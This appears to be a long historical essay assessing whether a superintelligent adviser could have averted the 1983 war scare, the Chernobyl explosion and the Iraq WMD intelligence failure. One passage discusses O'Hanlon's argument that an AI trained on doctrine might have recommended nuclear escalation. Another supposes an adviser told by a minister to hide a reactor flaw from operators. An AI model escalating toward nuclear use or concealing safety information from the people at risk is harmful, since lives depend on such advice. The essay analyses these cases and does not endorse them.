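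CIA analysts, however, believed that Soviet doctrine did include launching on warning, according to a CIA paper published by the National Security Archive and based partly on secret Warsaw Pact writings. Podvig's account is more persuasive for September 1983 because he describes the actual chain of command and explains that Soviet geography left too little time for such a launch. The historian Simon Miles adds in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that the General Staff immediately accepted Petrov's conclusion.

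So Petrov probably did not prevent a war by himself. Podvig still admires him, because it took courage to tell proud superiors that their computers were wrong, and Petrov could not know what they would do if he confirmed the attack.

### Able Archer and the general who waited

Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters practised releasing nuclear weapons. In the 1983 script, wars in the Middle East spread to Europe, and the Soviet army invaded West Germany using chemical weapons. NATO replied with nuclear strikes on East European cities and then attacked the whole Warsaw Pact. The White House kept Reagan and other senior figures out of the exercise to show that it was only a rehearsal.

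British intelligence later noted several changes from earlier years. NATO used new message formats, and the players moved their imaginary forces from normal readiness through each stage of alert instead of starting at general alert. The exercise would therefore have sounded more like the approach of a real war to a Soviet eavesdropper.

Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who headed intelligence for the US Air Forces in Europe during the exercise, described the Soviet response in a memo in January 1989, as he was retiring. The State Department printed the memo in an official history in 2021 and later deleted it without notice. The National Security Archive has republished the missing pages.

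On the morning of 5 November 1983, Perroots read that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone on heightened alert three days earlier. Each regiment was to arm one squadron and have it ready within thirty minutes. If the order applied to every regiment, at least 108 aircraft were involved. One squadron had asked to leave off its jamming pods because of an unexpected problem with weight and balance. Perroots's analysts inferred that the crews were loading weapons for a real war, in a combination they had never carried before.

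Perroots's commander, General Billy Minter, asked him whether to raise the alert level of real American forces. Perroots said that the Soviets were probably reacting to Able Archer and that he had too little evidence to justify an alert, but that he would watch closely. Minter did not raise the alert level, and the Soviet units stood down some days later.

On 2 December, American eavesdroppers reported that another Soviet air army had gone on alert, and that its measures had included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". The Soviets had also secretly grounded aircraft. Western analysts missed this for a week because the pause in flying ran into a weekend and then a Soviet holiday. Perroots wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known all this at the time.

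Perroots gave good advice partly because he did not know how alarming the situation was, which counts against the idea that more information always helps. He later learned that KGB analysts had expected a Western attack to begin from an alert stage called State Orange, and American forces were simulating that stage when Minter asked his question. A real American alert could have looked to the KGB like the attack its analysts expected.

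A superintelligent adviser would have needed to interpret the evidence as well as collect it. The Soviets might have been posturing, frightened or preparing to attack. Raising the American alert would have achieved little if they were posturing and could have been disastrous if they were frightened. It would have helped only if they were preparing to attack, and the limited Soviet alert was weak evidence of that because the Americans had seen no other Soviet strategic forces join it. The adviser would probably have recommended not raising the American alert, as Perroots did, and taking quiet precautions that the Soviets could not see.

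### Did Moscow expect an attack?

Perroots's memo prompted an investigation by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers. Its members and staff read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. In February 1990 they reported that the United States might have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". They had little doubt that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets, and they thought some Soviet forces had been preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike.

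The board especially criticized two 1984 intelligence estimates. In both, the agencies said they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war, and they treated most of the talk of war as propaganda. Yet the analysts admitted that they did not know how the Soviet leadership made decisions and had not examined its reaction to the exercise in detail. The board wanted them to set out several explanations and compare the risks of being wrong about each.

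Miles thinks the board was wrong about the danger. He used East German and Czechoslovak archives and interviews with Soviet officers, whereas the board relied on Western sources. The East German military knew the script of the exercise in advance and did not think it reflected NATO's intentions. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. Soviet officers listened to NATO's nuclear communications every hour and believed they would recognise an order to fire. When the Politburo, the ruling committee of the Communist Party, met on 15 and 24 November, it did not discuss a NATO attack.

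He also plays down RYaN, a Soviet intelligence project that many accounts treat as the source of the panic. Its designers wanted computers to detect preparations for a nuclear strike from signs such as full car parks at government offices, blood drives and the removal of museum treasures. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the main decisions about the project had still not been made. The designers did not settle on their 292 indicators until 1986.

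Andropov seems to have expected pressure more than an attack. In 1981, as head of the KGB, he told the East German security minister that the Americans were preparing for war but did not want to start one. "They are not building factories and palaces in order to destroy them," he said. In June 1983 he warned a visiting American that war could come through miscalculation.

Miles's evidence is strong on the Politburo but weaker on the air force. The KGB's archives remain largely closed, and former Soviet commanders had reasons to deny that they had panicked. Miles notes that the alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise reached the use of nuclear weapons. Commanders who feared an attack would be unlikely to end an alert then. But Perroots recalled that photographs taken around that day showed fully armed fighters still on alert. Even the dates of the exercise are uncertain, as the exchange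 in Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) shows. Perroots thought it began on 3 November, while Miles dates it from the 7th.

Miles held to his view in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021), after the State Department had published Perroots's memo. CIA historian Benjamin Fischer had also called the fears of war exaggerated in a 1997 study for the agency, because the superpowers were not in a crisis anywhere that was likely to escalate. No good evidence shows that the Kremlin came close to ordering an attack. The memo does show that some Soviet commanders took nuclear precautions, and they could have done so while the Politburo discussed the economy. If an accident or an American alert had followed, those commanders would have had to interpret it first.

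### What reached Reagan

The most famous reports of Soviet fear came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was working for British intelligence. He told the British that the KGB had ordered its stations abroad to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. Officers had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it, and their reports made headquarters more anxious. Gordievsky never believed in the threat himself. He also knew nothing about the alert in Germany and Poland, the part of the story that worried Perroots most, so he could not confirm it.

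Britain passed some of his reports to Washington. In a 1988 interview with an American official, Reagan's former national security adviser Robert McFarlane said he had discussed them with the president several times during 1983 and early 1984. According to McFarlane, Reagan thought the Soviets were either paranoid "in strange ways we could not let bother us" or pretending to be afraid to influence him. Either way, Reagan thought he should carry on.

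But in his diary on 18 November 1983, a week after Able Archer ended, Reagan (1983) described the Soviets as "so paranoid about being attacked" that the Americans ought to tell them, without being soft on them, that nobody intended to attack. He and George Shultz, the secretary of state, discussed setting up a small group of experts to help open channels to Moscow. In his memoirs, Reagan wrote that he had begun to realise that many Soviet officials feared an American first strike.

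Reagan's diary deserves more weight because he wrote it at the time, but it mentions neither Gordievsky nor the exercise. McFarlane's recollections don't settle the matter either. According to the National Security Archive, he told an interviewer in 2009 that the Soviet reaction to Able Archer had been on Reagan's mind during a trip to Asia from 8 to 14 November. That is hard to reconcile with McFarlane's 1988 account, and American intelligence paid little attention to the Soviet reaction that month.

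Much of the evidence about the war scare arrived too late to influence Reagan's speech of 16 January 1984, which called for dialogue with the Soviet Union. The British summary of the exercise dates from March 1984, and Gordievsky's full account reached a few American officials in October 1985, after he escaped from Moscow. According to the National Security Archive, CIA director William Casey told Reagan in a 1984 memo that costly Soviet military measures made the Soviet fear look more genuine. But Casey's analysts had argued in December 1983 that Moscow was playing up the danger. Reagan met Gordievsky in July 1987. In the diary entries published by Unredacted (2013), Reagan wrote about getting Gordievsky's family out of Russia and did not mention the war scare.

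### Why Reagan changed his approach

Beth Fischer argues in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that the events of that autumn made Reagan fear that confrontation could get out of control. American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination* presents both her argument and the view that he remained a hard-liner and simply accepted the concessions Mikhail Gorbachev later offered as Soviet leader. Fear of nuclear war could also come from sources other than spies. In October Reagan had watched *The Day After*, a television film in which Soviet missiles destroy a town in Kansas, and he wrote that it left him "greatly depressed".

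McFarlane said that Reagan had always planned to build up American strength in his first term and negotiate in his second. If so, the January speech followed from an existing plan. A memo written that month by Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on the White House staff, fits this account. Matlock wrote that Soviet leaders were not very nervous about war in the near future, though they worried about the military balance in five or ten years. He could therefore support dialogue without believing in a war scare.

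In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner instead credits the critics of the arms race, and he thinks American officials did listen to them. This may explain why Reagan wanted to be seen negotiating, but it does not explain his private diary entry about Soviet paranoia.

The reports of Soviet fear probably changed what Reagan thought he had to tell Moscow more than they changed his decision to negotiate. He had believed that the Soviets knew America would never attack first, but by mid-November he no longer took that for granted. Senior officials met that month to discuss relations with Moscow over the coming year, according to minutes at the Reagan Library. The State Department describes 1984 as a year of trying to restart arms talks, and the two governments did not agree on new ones until January 1985.

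Reagan could act on the reports because offering reassurance was easy, whereas Tojo's advisers had nothing so easy to offer. Telling the Soviets that he did not plan to attack would make a mistake less likely if they really were afraid, and he would lose little if they were pretending. He could also keep his new missiles and his military budget.

### Would a machine have followed doctrine?

In Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, Michael O'Hanlon argues that AI might have done worse than the people in charge in both 1962 and 1983. He imagines a system trained on the doctrine of the time. It might have recommended air strikes in 1962, as most of Kennedy's advisers did, whereas Kennedy held back. In Petrov's place it might have interpreted five missiles as an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership, and in Perroots's place it would probably have recommended at least a nuclear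 alert. O'Hanlon therefore supports the 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that AI should never decide to launch a nuclear war.

The danger he describes is real. Petrov's instructions were to rely on the computer, which was wrong. RYaN would have been a closer match if its designers had finished it, because a system built to look for signs of a surprise attack will find some in any large government when it is busy. War games played by current language models are more direct evidence of how such systems behave.

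O'Hanlon's example is less clear than he suggests. Petrov's best argument against the alarm was the doctrine he had learned in training, that an American attack would be massive. A machine with the same training might have rejected the alarm for the same reason. O'Hanlon also assumes that Soviet doctrine probably required immediate retaliation, but Podvig denies that it did.

O'Hanlon's argument works best against a machine that makes the decision itself, or one that cannot question what it has learned. A superintelligent adviser would leave the decision to people and could question the doctrine it had been taught. It would also know how often new sensors fail, where the sun was and how an American alert would look from Moscow. O'Hanlon concedes that very good AI might have recommended restraint, perhaps more reliably than some humans. The harder problem for a government would be telling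 the two kinds of machine apart before a crisis, since both would usually give the same answers in peacetime.

### How much an adviser could have helped

Soviet engineers could have found the satellite fault before it caused a false alarm, and an adviser would very probably have helped them do so. Soviet fear of an attack was harder to measure. An honest adviser in Washington could have said only that the fear might be real, but that would have been better than the intelligence agencies' confident denials.

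Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. Perroots's analysts did not receive the most secret intercepts, and the 1984 estimates gave Reagan one explanation when he needed several. An adviser with access to all the files would have helped most with this problem. Before the exercise, it could have warned commanders that the Soviets might react strongly and suggested moving the exercise away from the November holiday, as Perroots later proposed.

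Getting American officials to believe an adviser's warning would have been harder, because they knew they were not going to attack and struggled to imagine that anyone thought otherwise. Reagan managed to, at least in part. The condition about preference, which had failed in Tokyo, held in both capitals, because neither government wanted a war and Reagan could reassure Moscow without giving up anything he valued.

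Control was only partial, because Reagan could change an exercise and Minter could leave his aircraft as they were, but neither could command the Soviet squadrons. Even so, all five conditions came closer to holding in 1983 than in 1941 or 1962. A superintelligent adviser would probably have prevented the September alarm and made the November exercise safer. That may not have averted a catastrophe, because the Soviet chain of command would probably have stopped the false alarm anyway, and nobody has shown how close the exercise came to causing a war.

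## The Chernobyl safety test, 1986

On 26 April 1986, the night shift at the Chernobyl nuclear power station, in Soviet Ukraine, was finishing a safety test on unit 4. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the button that should have stopped the chain reaction, but the shutdown system destroyed the reactor, which exploded about seven seconds later. Two workers died that night, 28 people soon died of radiation sickness, and the authorities moved more than 100,000 people out of the surrounding area. The night shift had trusted the shutdown system, whereas Stanislav Petrov had been right to distrust a Soviet warning system in September 1983.

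Nobody in the control room meant to gamble or had to guess an enemy's intentions. Soviet engineers had measured the fault in the shutdown system more than two years earlier, partly on unit 4 itself, but the operators who pressed the shutdown button did not know about it.

### Two flaws in the reactor

Chernobyl's reactors were a Soviet design called the RBMK. The core was a stack of graphite blocks 7 metres high and nearly 12 metres across. About 1,660 vertical tubes ran through it, holding uranium fuel and cooling water. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split more atoms. Neutrons do this far more readily when they move slowly, and the graphite slowed them down. The water carried off the heat and partly boiled, and the steam drove two turbines. Operators controlled the power by raising and lowering 211 rods that absorbed neutrons.

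Water absorbs some neutrons too. When it turned to steam, more neutrons survived and the graphite kept slowing them, so the power rose and boiled more water. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, where "void" means steam bubbles. Muellner (2019) explains in *Three Decades after Chernobyl* that in most Western reactors water slows the neutrons, so losing it stops the chain reaction.

The designers knew about this effect but badly underestimated it. People can control a reactor only because a small share of the neutrons, called β and equal to about half of one percent, emerges seconds late. If each generation of neutrons outnumbers the last by more than β, the chain reaction no longer depends on the late ones, and the power can multiply in a fraction of a second. The designers calculated that if all the cooling water turned to steam, this surplus would rise to 2β and then fall below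 zero, shutting the reactor down. In a core with well-used fuel, the surplus actually kept rising to about 5β.

Low power made this worse. At the reactor's pressure, steam takes up about twenty times as much room as the same weight of water. If steam and water move at the same speed, boiling 5% of the water by weight fills about half the tube with steam, and boiling another 5% raises that share only to about 69%. A small rise in power therefore had a much larger effect in a core with almost no steam than in one running normally.

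The control rods also had a design flaw. Each rod had 4.5 metres of graphite hanging below its absorbing section to keep water out of the channel when the rod was up. With the rod fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. When the rod came down, the graphite pushed that water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the power there rose before the absorbing section arrived. The rods moved at 0.4 metres a second, so they took about three seconds to push the water out and eighteen to go all the way in.

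The danger came from fully raising nearly all the rods and then dropping them together. A single rod made little difference, and a rod already well into the core had no water left to push out.

The operators had a figure that tracked this danger, although nobody had told them that it did. The operating reactivity margin was roughly the number of rods' worth of absorber still in the core. Below 26 they needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and at 15 they had to shut down. They thought the limit existed to help them keep the power even across a very large core. In 1991 a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg reported what the emergency shutdown did at different margins. At 30 it cut the reaction strongly, at 15 it removed less than β in the first six seconds, and at 7 it sped the reaction up for the first eight seconds. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl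 Accident* (1992) reprints the commission's report.

### The test and the night

If the station lost its outside electricity, the reactor would still need pumps to cool it, and the emergency diesel generators took about a minute to start. The designers planned to power the pumps during that minute from the turbine, which keeps spinning for a while after its steam stops. Unit 4 went into service in December 1983 before anyone had tested this plan on the unit. In earlier tests at the station the voltage had dropped too quickly, and by 1986 engineers had an improved regulator to try. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer, drew up the test programme. He planned to run the test just before the unit closed for maintenance, with the reactor producing 700 to 1,000 megawatts of heat instead of its full 3,200.

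The operators began reducing power at about 01:00 on 25 April and reached half power before 04:00. At 14:00 they disconnected the emergency cooling system, as the programme required. The grid controller in Kyiv then asked them to keep supplying electricity, and the reactor ran at half power for another nine hours. The operators resumed the reduction at 23:10, and at midnight a new shift took over.

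At 00:05 the reactor was at 720 megawatts, within the planned range, but its power kept falling. At 00:28, while an operator was switching between two automatic control systems, power dropped from about 500 megawatts to 30. The IAEA first blamed the operator. Later investigators could not establish the cause, and some suspected the equipment.

The crew decided to bring the power back up. This was difficult because xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, builds up in a reactor whose power has just dropped. They pulled out more rods to compensate, and by about 01:00 the reactor was steady at 200 megawatts. At 01:03 and 01:07 they started the two reserve pumps, so all eight were running. The extra water left almost no steam in the core and absorbed still more neutrons, so the crew had to pull out more rods.

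The margin had now fallen to about eight rods. The operators did not know this, because the computer that calculated it stood some 50 metres from their controls, took 10 to 15 minutes for a full calculation and was unreliable at low power. Engineers at another station calculated the figure after the accident from a magnetic tape.

At 01:23:04 the crew shut off steam to the turbine. The four pumps it powered slowed, and water flow fell by 10 to 15% over the next 35 seconds. The automatic controls kept the reactor's power steady. At 01:23:40 the shift foreman told the operator to press the emergency shutdown button, AZ-5. Three seconds later, alarms signalled that the power was rising too fast. Fuel broke up in the lower part of the core and burst its tubes, and the steam lifted the reactor's 2,000-tonne lid, which jammed the control rods on their way down. David Mosey puts the peak at between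 140 and 400 times full power in an extract from his book *Reactor Accidents*, published by Nuclear Engineering International.

### Who already knew

On 30 November 1975 an accident at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactivity. Its operators had been running it well below the 15-rod margin. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect, but in May 1976 a commission of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which was responsible for the design, concluded that the steam problem remained unsolved and called for a faster shutdown system, which no RBMK had ten years later. According to Dyatlov, the limits of 26 and 15 rods were added to the rulebook after the Leningrad accident, so operators received the limits without the reason for them.

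Engineers measured the rod effect in late 1983, while starting up the Ignalina station in Lithuania and unit 4 at Chernobyl. On 2 February 1984 Y. M. Cherkashov, deputy head of the institute that had designed the reactor, wrote about it to the directors of the RBMK stations, including Viktor Bryukhanov at Chernobyl. In a translation published by the history website Forgotten Chernobyl, Cherkashov called the effect "a known phenomenon" and listed several remedies. Operators could limit the number of fully raised rods to 150 and keep the others inserted at least half a metre, and designers could lengthen the link between rod and graphite so that no water remained below the graphite.

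In the letter, Cherkashov reported only a small effect, at most 0.01β from a manual rod and 0.03β from lowering 24 emergency rods. He added that nobody had seen it when all the rods fell together, because some had always been partly inserted. On the night of the test, hardly any rods were partly inserted. Dyatlov later cited calculations that the falling rods had added about 1β.

The Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific supervisor, was more worried. Its scientists warned that the margin would shrink when power fell by half, that an emergency shutdown might then speed up the reaction, and that closer study would probably reveal other dangers. They also proposed new rods and a limit on raising them fully. Shteynberg's commission thought these measures, which nobody carried out at Chernobyl, might have prevented the accident.

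### Why the fixes were slow

Part of the answer is honest misjudgement. The IAEA found a widespread belief that the conditions in which the rod effect mattered would never occur. Shteynberg's commission thought the designers knew about each flaw but had never calculated the flaws' combined effect. It blamed this partly on poor computers, since adequate models became available only shortly before the accident.

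Secrecy kept outsiders from correcting the mistake. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building had grown out of the nuclear weapons programme, and nobody could enter its closed cities without special permission, according to an interview in Nuclear Engineering International. A separate Ministry of Energy ran the power stations. Until 1984 the nuclear safety committee belonged to the ministry whose designs it checked. In a documentary quoted by the Daily Express, the historian Serhii Plokhy says the flaw behind the Leningrad accident was "top secret".

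The designers also had their reputation to protect. Soviet rules from 1974 required the button to stop the chain reaction quickly and reliably. Mosey argues that a manual explaining the true purpose of the margin would have tacitly admitted that the reactor broke those rules. According to the Chornobyl power station's own history, *Reasons and scale of the accident*, the industry's leaders responded to the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania by declaring that such a thing was impossible under socialism.

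Efforts to keep electricity cheap and its supply steady also affected safety. Leaving fuel in the reactor for longer made electricity cheaper but strengthened the steam effect. The designers had set most emergency signals to reduce power gradually instead of stopping the reactor, so that the grid would not suddenly lose a large supplier.

The speed of the fixes after the explosion shows how much these motives mattered. Within six weeks officials had announced extra absorbers, a higher minimum margin and a new top position for the rods, 1.2 metres inside the core. Engineers could have made that last change, a stopgap, at any time before the accident, because they only had to adjust the switch that stopped each rod at the top. New rods and a faster shutdown system took longer.

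### How the blame moved

The Soviet leadership learned about the design flaws quickly. The working notes of the Politburo (1986) record that on 3 July Boris Shcherbina, who led the government's investigation, called the operators' mistakes the main cause. But he also described the steam effect and said the rods could make it worse as they began to enter the core. In August a Soviet delegation told experts at the IAEA in Vienna that the accident had resulted from an extremely improbable combination of staff violations, and did not mention the rod effect.

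The IAEA's advisory group largely accepted this account. Its 1986 report, INSAG-1, blamed "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules" combined with features of the reactor (quoted in Muellner). In 1987 a Soviet court sentenced Bryukhanov, Dyatlov and the chief engineer, Nikolai Fomin, to up to ten years in prison. Soviet experts first acknowledged the rod effect abroad later that year. The advisory group revised its findings in a 1992 report, INSAG-7, after Shteynberg's commission had examined the charges against the staff.

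| Charge against the operators | What the later investigations found | Effect on the accident |
|---|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts | No rule forbade it | Made the steam effect stronger |
| They let the margin fall too low | True: it was about 8, and the limit was 15 | Made the shutdown button dangerous |
| They disconnected the emergency cooling | The chief engineer had approved it, though Shteynberg's commission still counted it as a violation | None |
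| They blocked the automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | The rules allowed this at low power | Delayed the explosion by about half a minute |
| They ran all eight pumps | No rule forbade it, but some pumps exceeded their permitted flow | Disputed |

INSAG-7 put more of the blame on the reactor's design, weak regulation and the failure to share experience between stations, but it also faulted the operators. The advisory group thought it especially wrong that they had changed the test on the spot, with the reactor in a very different condition from the one planned.

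Dyatlov rejected even this in a 1991 article for Nuclear Engineering International. He wrote that the control room had been quiet and that no alarm had sounded before the foreman gave the order. The crew had agreed to press the button as soon as they shut off the steam to the turbine, and Dyatlov noticed that the foreman, for some reason, had not given the order at once. He argued that the delay made no difference, because by then any use of the emergency shutdown would have caused the explosion, and a prompt order would only have brought it forward by 36 seconds. He called the design "the sole reason" for the accident.

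Dyatlov admitted that the crew had overlooked the falling margin. In a second article, published in Nuclear Engineering International in 1995, he argued that this mattered little. He calculated that losing 25 rods of margin changed the steam effect by about 0.5%, so losing the seven rods between 15 and 8 changed it by only 0.14%, when the effect already stood at 2.5 to 3%. His arithmetic is right, but it leaves out how the margin affected the emergency shutdown. By the commission's figures, the shutdown still worked weakly at a margin of 15 rods, but at 7 it raised reactivity instead of lowering it. The missing rods therefore mattered a great deal, although Dyatlov is right that nobody had told the crew why.

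Several points are still in dispute. The advisory group believed the crew settled for 200 megawatts because they could not get back to 700. Dyatlov said he chose 200 because it was enough, and that he had originally written down 700 with a different test in mind. He had been imprisoned over the accident, so he had reason to present the lower power as a deliberate choice. Shteynberg's commission thought the accident might not have happened at 700 megawatts, but nobody had done the calculations to check.

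Experts have also disagreed about whether the rods alone could have destroyed the reactor. The design institute argued that something else must have contributed, such as failing pumps. The Kurchatov Institute tested thirteen explanations against the data and found that only the rod effect fit the data. The instruments recorded no rise in power before the operator pressed the button. That makes the rods the most likely trigger, and the steam effect then turned a local surge into an explosion.

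### What an adviser could have told the shift

An adviser in the control room would have needed very little information. The station's files held the 1983 measurements from unit 4 and Bryukhanov's copy of the letter. The operating manual contained curves for estimating the effect of xenon, and Chornobyl NPP says an operator using them would have put the margin at 15 or 16 rods at 01:00. The adviser could have done this calculation instantly and repeated it as each rod came out.

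But an adviser that knew the manual and not the flaw in the control rods could itself have caused the explosion. When the margin reached 15, it would have told the crew to shut down at once, and they would have pressed AZ-5. Shteynberg's commission thought it likely that an emergency shutdown at any time after about 00:30 would have damaged the core.

With that knowledge, the adviser would have told the crew not to raise the power again after it dropped at 00:28. If they had already raised it, the adviser could have suggested a slower shutdown. The reactor had 24 short rods that entered from below, where the danger was. The crew could have inserted those first and then lowered the others a few at a time. In 1977, the designers had proposed inserting the short rods automatically in an emergency.

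Dyatlov would almost certainly have agreed to stop. The unit was about to close for maintenance anyway, so abandoning the test would have meant some embarrassment and another attempt later. He was also in the control room, and the radiation nearly killed him. By the earlier threshold calculation, he had so little to lose by stopping that even a tiny known risk of an explosion should have stopped him. He trusted the emergency shutdown button, but the adviser could have shown him measurements from his own reactor that gave reason to doubt it.

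### Advice to the managers and designers

Bryukhanov told the Politburo that he had not known why the 15-rod limit existed or that a similar accident had happened at Leningrad. Cherkashov's 1984 letter does not prove him wrong, because it does not mention the limit. An adviser could have connected the letter, the limit and the Leningrad accident.

The managers also had experience that seemed to show the button was safe. RBMK stations had made 381 emergency shutdowns in the previous five years without causing an explosion. An adviser would have pointed out that this was weak evidence. Even if all 381 had taken place under the same conditions, the record would be compatible with a risk of up to about 0.8% per shutdown (3 divided by 381, a standard rule of thumb for 95% confidence). Most of the shutdowns had presumably begun with many more rods in the core.

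The stations' records also contained a clue. Dyatlov wrote that operators had sometimes seen signals of excessive power just after an emergency shutdown and had dismissed them as false because nobody could explain them. Shteynberg's commission quotes a complaint that the Ministry of Energy had ignored such signals. An adviser limited to the files, but able to read the logs from every station, would have had a good chance of noticing the pattern and connecting it to the rod measurements.

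Bryukhanov received double pay for meeting the electricity quota, and the staff's pay also depended on output, so he might have resisted if the adviser had told him to close the station until it had new rods. But the immediate remedy was to keep the rods partly inserted, and the manual let a station tighten its rules with the designers' consent. He would probably have asked for that consent if he had understood that the shutdown button could blow up a reactor.

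The designers knew about the rods but not how much damage they could do. Even a crude estimate from Cherkashov's figures should have worried them. If 24 emergency rods added 0.03β, all 211 might add about 0.26β. But if each of the 139 manual rods could add 0.01β, as the worst one did, together they would add 1.39β, enough for a runaway reaction. The effects of separate rods don't simply add up, so neither figure is a forecast, but the wide gap between them was a reason to do the full calculation. A superintelligent adviser could have done it without waiting for better Soviet computers.

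It is less certain that the designers would have believed the answer. According to Dyatlov, V. Ivanov of the Kurchatov Institute had worked out the true size of the steam effect several years before the accident, and later measurements confirmed it, but the institute's administrators did not believe him. An adviser with a long record of correct forecasts would have been harder to dismiss. The designers were also not opposed to changing the rod, since they had prepared a new one by December 1984. They did not treat the change as urgent, but a convincing forecast of an explosion would probably have persuaded them to.

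### Advice to the ministry

A lack of information explains the failures of senior officials least well. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building's own commission had warned it in 1976. At the Politburo meeting, Valery Legasov, a leading scientist at the Kurchatov Institute, said that people had known about the reactor's weak spot for 15 years. The KGB had also compiled a list of the RBMK's design flaws after 1983, according to LB.ua's *Purely Soviet (self-)destruction*, an article based on the archives of Ukraine's security service. Its reports on the station's defects went to Communist Party officials but changed little. Information about the RBMK's flaws reached people near the top but was not passed down, whereas in 1962 the bad news about the palm trees had never reached Khrushchev.

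The ministry's leaders defended the reactor even after it had exploded. Efim Slavsky, the minister, told the Politburo that it was a good, durable machine and that the staff at Chernobyl had caused the explosion themselves. His deputy, Alexander Meshkov, said that it was safe if people followed the rules. By July 1986 both men were trying to escape blame, so their statements are imperfect evidence of what they would have done before the accident. The statements do show how much the reactor's reputation mattered to them.

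An adviser could still have appealed to that interest, since an explosion would hurt the ministry's reputation far more than a repair. It could have suggested presenting the new rod position as routine modernisation, to spare the ministry a public confession. Slavsky might well have accepted a cheap, quiet change, but he would have been much less likely to agree to replace every rod, reduce the output of every RBMK or tell the operators about Leningrad. If he had ordered the adviser to keep the flaw secret from the stations, a loyal adviser would have argued with him and then perhaps obeyed. The outcome for the people at Chernobyl would therefore have depended heavily on whether the adviser answered to the shift or to the minister.

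### The five conditions at Chernobyl

The fact could be known, because engineers had measured the rod effect and the rest of the information was in the station's files. It did not reach the people who needed it, which was the condition that failed most clearly. Dyatlov and his crew would probably have believed an adviser who showed them the measurements, and they had no reason to value the test above their lives. They also controlled the outcome until at least about half past midnight, and no opponent could undo a good decision. A superintelligent adviser with access to the files would therefore very probably have prevented the explosion of 26 April.

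The adviser could have saved unit 4 by telling a few men one fact, but it could not have made the other RBMK reactors safe by advising their operators. Shteynberg's commission believed that a large break in the cooling pipes could have caused an equally serious accident, whatever the operators did. To remove that danger, the ministry would have had to accept lower output and admit a mistake, so the condition about preference might not have been met.

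## The Iraq War and the weapons that were not there, 2003

On 20 March 2003 the United States, Britain and a few allies invaded Iraq. Their leaders believed that its ruler, Saddam Hussein, was hiding chemical and biological weapons and trying to build nuclear ones, but he was doing neither. Baghdad fell within three weeks, but the insurgency and civil war that followed killed about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis.

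Before the Iraq War, American intelligence agencies gave their government a false account of Iraq's weapons and a fairly accurate forecast of an invasion's consequences. Officials built the public case for war on the false account and paid little attention to the forecast. A superintelligent adviser could have corrected the account and urged President George W. Bush to take the forecast seriously. Whether he would then have decided against invading depends on why he wanted to remove Saddam Hussein, which historians still dispute.

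### What the agencies claimed

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors discovered that Iraq had been much closer to building a nuclear bomb than the CIA had thought. They spent seven years dismantling Iraq's weapons programmes and left in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft bombed the country. From then on, intelligence agencies had very few sources inside Iraq.

A National Intelligence Estimate sets out the agreed view of all the American intelligence agencies. Until October 2002, they had never written one on Iraq's weapons programmes. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate intelligence committee's 2004 report, members of the committee asked for one in September 2002, while Congress was debating whether to authorise force. The agencies finished it in about three weeks.

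The White House later released the intelligence estimate's main conclusions, *Key Judgments* (2002). The agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. They had moderate confidence that it did not yet have a nuclear bomb but would probably have one by 2007 to 2009. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a large team of American, British and Australian experts, spent more than a year looking for these weapons and for signs of a nuclear program.

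| | The estimate, October 2002 | The Iraq Survey Group's findings, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Probably 100 to 500 tonnes of agents, much of it made in the past year | No stockpile; Iraq had destroyed its secret one in 1991, and a few old shells remained |
| Biological weapons | Every key part of the programme active, with factories on wheels | No weapons and no mobile factories |
| Nuclear weapons | Programme restarted | Programme ended in 1991 and never restarted |
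| Drone aircraft | Probably meant to spread germs | No link to germ weapons |
| Missiles | Some could fly beyond the permitted 150 km | True |

Charles Duelfer, who led the group, told senators that some old weapons might still turn up, though this was unlikely, according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. In 2005 a presidential commission led by the former senator Charles Robb and the judge Laurence Silberman said the agencies were "dead wrong in almost all" of their prewar judgements (quoted by the Arms Control Association).

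Some experts disagreed at the time. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought the evidence did not make "a compelling case" that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, and it called the reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". Air Force intelligence thought the drones were too small to be meant mainly for spreading germs and were probably for reconnaissance. The version that the CIA published that October included little of this. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* underlines the words the CIA left out, which include many of the dissents and caveats.

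### How the errors arose

According to the commission's findings, reproduced in OnTheIssues' *Report of the Commission on Intelligence on WMDs* (2005), the claim about a nuclear programme "hinged chiefly" on aluminium tubes. Iraq had been trying to buy tens of thousands of them. CIA analysts thought they were for centrifuges, which spin at high speed to enrich uranium. Centrifuge experts at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were poorly suited to that. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed, and thought the tubes were much more likely to be for artillery rockets because of how many Iraq wanted, how it tested them and how little it did to hide the purchase. The tubes were 81 millimetres in diameter, the same as a rocket Iraq already made. The CIA analysts replied that the specifications were too exacting for rockets, and the Army's rocket specialists wrongly backed them.

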